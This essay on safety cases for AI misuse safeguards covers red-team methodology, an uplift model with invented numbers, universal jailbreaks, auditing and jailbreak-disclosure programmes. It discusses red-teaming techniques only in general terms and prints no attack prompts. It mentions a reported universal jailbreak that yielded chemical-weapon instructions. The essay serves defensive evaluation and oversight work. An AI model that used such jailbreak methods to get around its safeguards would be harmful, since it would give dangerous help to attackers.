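Severity ratings describe only jailbreaks that have been found, so before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate how much harm undiscovered jailbreaks could cause and persuade others that the estimate is sound. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a method that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument whose evidence makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

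The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards. Once a model can give dangerous help, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

### From red-teaming to an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents this second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. It builds on the UK AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation. Under the five steps in those principles, a developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

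A strong assurance starts with a threat model, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may not slow down a government. Clymer and colleagues consider novices working alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The developer also needs experts to confirm that the model could not raise the risk above the acceptable limit in any other way. Otherwise, the argument could be correct about novices but not cover anyone else.

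Experts then write a set of requests that represent the help such a person would need. Red-teamers try to get answers from the safeguarded model, and an assessor grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfill after a given amount of work.

The test should be easier for testers than the real task would be for attackers, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Clymer and colleagues would let testers start with the easiest requests, use the internet and other AI models, and buy jailbreaks on the black market. They would hire people who have a record of breaking safeguards and own no shares in the developer, pay them bonuses for succeeding, and drop those who do much worse than the rest.

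Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds time to their score. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

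Clymer and colleagues turn effort into harm with what they call an uplift model:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates this with no assistant, with an unprotected one and with a safeguarded one. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*), by slowing attackers down:

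*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests of an unprotected assistant. E(*r*) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Attackers who persist make the same progress later, but some give up first.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that each success does $10 million of damage, and that the developer has promised to add no more than $5 million a year in expected harm. For every day of useful help, red-teamers needed two days to get past the safeguards, so someone with nine months gets only as far as they would in three months with an unprotected assistant. The table shows the chance that an attempt succeeds. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

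| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10 | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.45** | **4.1** | **0.8** |

To find how many successful attacks the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the 0.45 a year that would succeed without it. Without safeguards, the assistant adds 3.65 a year, or $36.5 million of harm. With safeguards, it adds 0.35, or $3.5 million, which is within the limit.

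The margin is small, though. With 143 attempts a year instead of 100, the added harm would pass $5 million, and nobody can estimate the number of would-be attackers that precisely. Only the two-day figure comes from testing the safeguards. The other figures come from tests of the unprotected model and from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with "highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally better than having no model. One advantage is that a critic can change a single assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

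### What would void the argument

The example holds only while attackers need those two days. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can use the assistant as if it had no safeguards, and the added harm rises toward a rate of $36.5 million a year. If we assume that it rises at once, the developer can afford about 16 days a year in which such a jailbreak works (in millions of dollars):

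3.5 + (36.5 − 3.5) × 16/365 ≈ 4.9.

Real harm would build up more slowly, because attackers need time to use what they learn. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. They acknowledge that the approach works poorly when a few answers can cause serious harm, or when an attacker can finish within days.

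A developer should write down before release which findings would void its argument. For the invented example, these could be:

- Universal jailbreaks have worked for more than 16 days in the past year.
- Someone gets a day of useful help for clearly less than two days of work.
- New evidence points to more than 142 attempts a year.
- The developer has changed the model, a classifier or its rules for banning accounts and has not repeated the tests.
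- The assistant has gained tools or knowledge that would make an unprotected version more dangerous.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that each finding in an outside audit list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true, which could happen within days or weeks.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

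A narrower claim needs less evidence than a full safety case does, as long as the developer states which claim it is making. The table covers the four readings of "significantly resistant".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack gets past the safeguards | A proof covering every possible input to the deployed system, which no amount of testing can replace | One working jailbreak |
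| A stated search finds no universal jailbreak | The version tested, the methods and number of attempts, the testers' access, the definition of "universal", and how often the judge misses a success | A universal jailbreak found by repeating the search or rechecking its answers |
| Breaking the safeguards costs more than the help is worth | Time and money spent by skilled, adaptive attackers, including the cost of bans, and an estimate of what the help is worth to the attacker | A cheaper attack, or a working jailbreak that anyone can copy |
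| The remaining harm is below a stated limit | A numerical limit, a threat model, tests with and without safeguards, estimates of attempts and damage, and measured repair times | A revised estimate above the limit, or the failure of an assumption that the estimate needs |

The second claim can still be true if a stronger search finds a universal jailbreak, but the finding shows how limited that claim was. Only the last claim is about how much harm the public would face. Search results and cost estimates inform that claim but can't replace it.

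### Tests that can support the case

The easiest place to start is with known attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists common jailbreak techniques and asks that no known or easily discovered version of them reliably gets help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks defences that other companies have already described publicly and put into use. Failing is therefore enough to reject a claim of strong resistance, while passing only justifies running more demanding tests.

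Those tests need people or programs that adapt their attacks to the target, with as much time and money as the threat model assumes attackers have. To test safeguards against the novices in Clymer and colleagues' example, testers would need up to $30,000 and months of searching. Testing a claim about criminal groups or governments would take far more, and a developer that can't run such a test should say that its claim doesn't cover them.

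Testers should attack the exact version that customers will use, or one that is demonstrably easier to break, because small differences matter. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer fixes known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in the test set before the next fix, whereas an attacker would benefit from only about three answers a day. So during the test, the developer also fixes known jailbreaks after every three answers a tester obtains.

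A strong assurance requires test results without safeguards as well as with them. In FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis of models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on that test, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only about 45% on the knowledge test, so a jailbreak of o1 would have been more serious. Either kind of test alone would have missed one of these differences.

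The automated judge that assesses the model's answers needs testing too. FAR.AI had two people independently label a fifth of the answers it used to check its judge. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But neither labeller had specialist knowledge of weapons. A developer that claims its model gives no useful help needs specialists to check at least a sample of the answers.

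A report should also state how many harmless requests the safeguards block, particularly requests from people whose legitimate work resembles the misuse being guarded against, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. This figure also helps predict how long the result will last, since a developer whose customers complain will probably loosen the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

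Repair times are harder to measure because the best-defended models rarely fail in testing. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response to jailbreaks before release. They also suggest making many variations of each jailbreak testers find and giving these to different testers, to see whether a repair blocks the underlying method or just one wording. To measure detection too, the developer could let testers use a new jailbreak without warning the staff who monitor accounts, and time how long the staff take to notice.

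### When the weights are public

Most of this argument can't be made for an open-weight model, whose safety case has to hold with every safeguard removed. Testing that requires the best available attackers to fine-tune the model, including specialists in the dangerous subject who know what training data to use.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its worst-case fine-tuning over several weeks and recommend changes. It did not ask them to repeat the fine-tuning, which is expensive. Reviewers can spot a weak method or a misread result, but they are less likely to discover an attack that OpenAI's team never thought of. For the most capable open-weight models, at least one outside team should therefore do its own fine-tuning.

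A developer could also argue that society can absorb the risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such measures make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do, even if the safeguards fail.

### Who should test, and what they may see

Outsiders struggle to check a developer's claims from its published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with similar documents from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depended on internal tools, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use.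 Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, but under a reassuring headline.

Simula assessed the reporting and did not test the models. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some subjects, but it found similar problems at those companies, so the problem is not limited to one developer. A developer that writes its own report chooses which result to emphasize.

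Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' claims using confidential information, which could include a model's internal workings, details of its training, company records and interviews with staff. For safeguards, useful records would include every red-team result, the thresholds at which classifiers block a request, and the list of customers for whom the company has switched them off. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

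| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly covers particular systems | The best current practice, and their recommended baseline |
| 2 | Relies less on the company's statements, with more confidential access and a broader look at the whole company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
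| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits today therefore depend on the developer's honesty. A developer could give auditors a stricter classifier than the one its customers face, or leave out a test with embarrassing results, and at the lower levels the auditors might not find out.

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments, so it stands to gain from strict rules on who may provide them. But Brundage and colleagues, writing from outside any single audit firm's business,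 raise a similar concern. They propose a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

### Letting outsiders report what they find

A safety case needs to account for jailbreaks that outsiders discover after release, but many companies give outsiders no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

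OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The public therefore hears about searches that found nothing, but may never hear about those that succeeded or how long the fixes took. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

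Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. But they want agreements to let researchers share a general description of the problem once the company has fixed it or a set period has passed, and report it to governments and other affected developers at any time. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close to this. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other companies.

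For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company at once. It would later publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but companies can choose not to engage.

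Repair times from a clearinghouse would be valuable evidence. In the invented example, the developer's whole argument fails if universal jailbreaks work for more than 16 days a year, and outsiders would currently have to take the developer's word for how many days they work.

### What current rules ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but publishing it does not by itself commit them to any particular level of resistance to manipulation.

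The EU AI Act has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to show how its practices match both that code and the Californian law. OpenAI says it applies the framework to models it has released and, for some risks, to models it uses only internally. Such a document could contain a complete safety case or just describe the company's procedures, so readers should look for a numerical limit and a list of findings that would invalidate the conclusion.

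The White House has set voluntary deadlines for outside auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor, with no penalty for missing the date. The companies also promised minimum internal controls by the end of January and a roadmap of technical controls for fields including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for settling the minimum controls.

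States may set standards for the auditors. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

OpenAI has also begun to use the language of safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training runs in which the model itself might misbehave, not customers' misuse of a finished model.

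OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), also covers misuse. Models and their safeguards must pass a review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. Outside parties test the protections against misuse, and OpenAI says it delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such reviews could examine everything a safety case should contain, but outsiders can check OpenAI's reasoning only if OpenAI shows them the argument, the limit it used and the results that counted against release.

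### Do safety cases invite advocacy?

People who have to argue that a product is safe may look for evidence that it is and stop once they have enough. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt has objected to safety cases for this reason. He thinks they worsen developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

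Feakins and colleagues, who come from that engineering tradition, think the fault lies in how AI researchers have used the method. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but rely mainly on careful decisions made throughout the design. An AI developer following their example would begin the safety case before training, when it could still filter the data, and keep revising it until it retired the model.

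Starting early doesn't remove the incentive to argue for release. Some AI researchers have suggested pairing each safety case with a "risk case" that argues the opposite, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases. A simpler protection is to fix the limit, and the conditions that would void the assurance, before anyone sees the results. The developer can still choose convenient assumptions, but it can't quietly change the limit after a bad test. The AI Security Institute recommends having outside experts criticise the full argument, and they are more likely to challenge the assumptions if their pay doesn't depend on the release.

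Without a safety case, a developer would still have to decide whether to release the model, probably using the same doubtful estimates. Writing those estimates down in a safety case at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

### Does publishing the tests help attackers?

Publishing some details would clearly help attackers. Anyone can copy a working prompt, and attackers who know which layer blocked them can defeat the layers one at a time. But readers don't need either to assess a safety case. They need the threat model, the size and methods of the search, the success rates, the judge's errors and the repair times, little of which would help someone write a better attack.

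Different readers can also receive different versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues published shortened examples of harmful answers and sent the complete ones privately to the affected companies.

Attackers can use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. That is a real drawback, but withholding the ranking gives limited protection to a model as easy to break as Grok 4.5. A hospital or school choosing a model is much less likely than an attacker to test it, and would learn of the weakness only if somebody published it.
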